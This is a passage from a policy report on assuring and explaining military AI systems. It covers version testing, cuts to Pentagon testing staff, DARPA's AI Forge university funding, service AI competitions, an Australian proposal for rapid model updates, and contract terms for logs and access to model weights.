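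The two versions could also agree about an image for different reasons. Comparing outputs would miss this, so the testers would need to check which cues each version used on a sample of the other 9,880 images. DARPA would combine diff testing with a verifiable record of where every component came from, including any code or training data that another AI generated. The aim is to tell a commander exactly which version is running and how the latest update has changed the risk.

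Another answer is to build models that need less study afterwards, and DARPA's CLARA programme might produce some. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA criticises the industry for tacking automated reasoning onto language models. A 30-day rule for commercial models favours the newest releases, so a CLARA system would have to do something for the forces that those models cannot.

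### Too few testers

Testers have the time and skills to use explanation methods, so cutting their numbers removes some of the most likely users. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth reduced the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by roughly half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to carry out the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI office began to build clearer test procedures this spring, but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

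These figures count people and programmes, and nobody knows how many faults the missing testers would have found. But it takes staff to run a trial that compares three groups of 20 analysts, or an experiment with planted cues. War on the Rocks says that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from its suppliers. An office without enough staff to check a supplier's accuracy figures is unlikely to have time to check the supplier's heat maps.

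President Trump's June memorandum called for a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could include people who know how to test explanations. Congress has yet to fund the corps, according to War on the Rocks. The 2026 defence act requires AI sandboxes, closed environments where staff can try out models safely.

The services could also stop repeating one another's work. Each has its own standard for how much evidence an assurance case needs. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers do not even have to read the Air Force's case. With a common standard, the Navy could start with the questions the Air Force had left open, though it would still need to test at sea. If the Air Force's case included evidence of which sensor readings the software relied on,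 the Navy could check whether its turbines produce the same ones.

### AI Forge and its first projects

DARPA accepts that companies will not solve these problems on their own, because research with no immediate commercial payoff remains "underfunded and under-explored". Its AI Forge programme, with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pays universities to do the research and gives them access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA hopes the companies will invest too if the work reduces the technical risk enough. It offers them university talent, more credibility in national security and a say in how people verify future AI systems.

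DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from June, proposes several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 universities replied. According to GovSignals, the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications and contracts. A Governing Council chooses which teams can present their ideas, decides which of those to fund, and watches a demonstration at the end.

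A Pentagon release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the first round's funding limit, and those projects would have to cover AI control and security as well as interpretability.

DARPA's first round has closed, but neither DARPA nor its partners appear to have announced an award. On 25 November the GovSignals site still carried a promise of a schedule for 23 October. A 12-month project that began in December would run until the end of 2027.

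The projects may also have trouble getting beyond level 4. National laboratories, federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres can't take part, although they often do the engineering that turns a university's result into a military prototype. DARPA's June request asked universities whether they had agreements with such organisations to help them scale up. The final demonstration is for the council, and the published steps don't include a trial with a military unit. Still, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command are among the sponsors, so potential buyers will be involved.

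Access through the cloud could also restrict the research. The first round provides models only this way and does not support teams that want to host them. Unless the companies give more access than their usual cloud services allow, researchers will find it easier to study an agent's behaviour from outside than to trace its causes inside the model. However, the teams must release their results under permissive open-source licences, so any supplier could build a successful method into its product, though an adversary could read it as well.

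### Laboratories, competitions and exercises

Competitions run by the services start much closer to the user. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding* describes a contest offering up to $12 million for several projects. The finalists presented their ideas to senior Space Force leaders on 7 October. One finalist came from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Another, ATWOOD, would use AI agents and simulations to recommend which weapon to use against which target.

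ExecutiveGov's *NPS Selects Nine R&D Projects for Digital Trident II* describes a similar scheme at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which teams refine and test their ideas with military users in the Pacific. One project, an interceptor for unmanned aircraft, is meant to go directly to the Marine Corps for further development. Another will automate flight planning for long-endurance drones.

ExecutiveGov does not describe explanation as the purpose of any of these projects, but explanation research might be more likely to reach the field as part of one of them than on its own. A small team could join ATWOOD, record why planners rejected its recommendations, and test whether a short account of the evidence reduced their errors. The team would have trained users, a realistic task and a possible buyer from the start, which DARPA's teams mostly lacked. The risk is that a project under pressure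 to show results would cut the experiment first.

The Pentagon is also designing a new way to measure its laboratories' performance, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. If the measure counted the tools that testers and operators use, laboratory managers would have a reason to finish an explanation tool after publishing the paper about it.

### Europe and Australia

The European Defence Fund pays companies and institutes from several countries to develop technology together, which can produce a prototype with more than one potential customer. Each country's defence ministry still decides what to buy. The European Defence Agency's white paper could give the ministries common terms for writing requirements, but none of them has to use it.

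The Australian proposal covers systems already in service. West and colleagues want a specialist support unit to update AI for the whole force between engagements, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. The unit would work under engineering controls like those the Australian Army applies when it modifies vehicles. They write that soldiers are currently free to adapt their tactics but not their equipment, and that procurement favours long cycles.

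Such a unit would be well suited to using explanation tools. Before it released a retrained launcher detector, its engineers could spend an hour checking whether the new version relied on the launcher or on mud in last week's images. They would be close enough to the operation to know what had changed, and they would understand the model better than the analyst does. So far the unit is only a proposal, and the proposal is mainly about adapting systems quickly, not explaining them.

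### Contract terms for logs and access

A ministry can obtain some of what it needs without waiting for new science, by writing it into the contract. For the launcher detector or an agent, useful terms would require the supplier to:

- keep a full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and software versions, which the ministry owns
- save a working copy of every version that enters service
- let government testers run experiments on the weights, if necessary at the supplier's own site
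- give the ministry the right to use operational data for testing and retraining

Courtney recommends a related measure, a standard AI bill of materials listing what a system contains. Investigators could use the list to help trace a faulty component and the saved copy to rerun the decision.

These terms cost money, and some suppliers will refuse to give outsiders access to their weights. The Pentagon has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can make eight suppliers compete. It loses part of that leverage if every supplier knows that the Pentagon must have the newest model within 30 days. It could waive the access requirement for a chatbot that drafts routine letters and insist on full access for software that recommends targets.

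Logs and saved copies should be easier to obtain than weights, since the supplier reveals less by providing them. They are also the hardest to replace after an accident.
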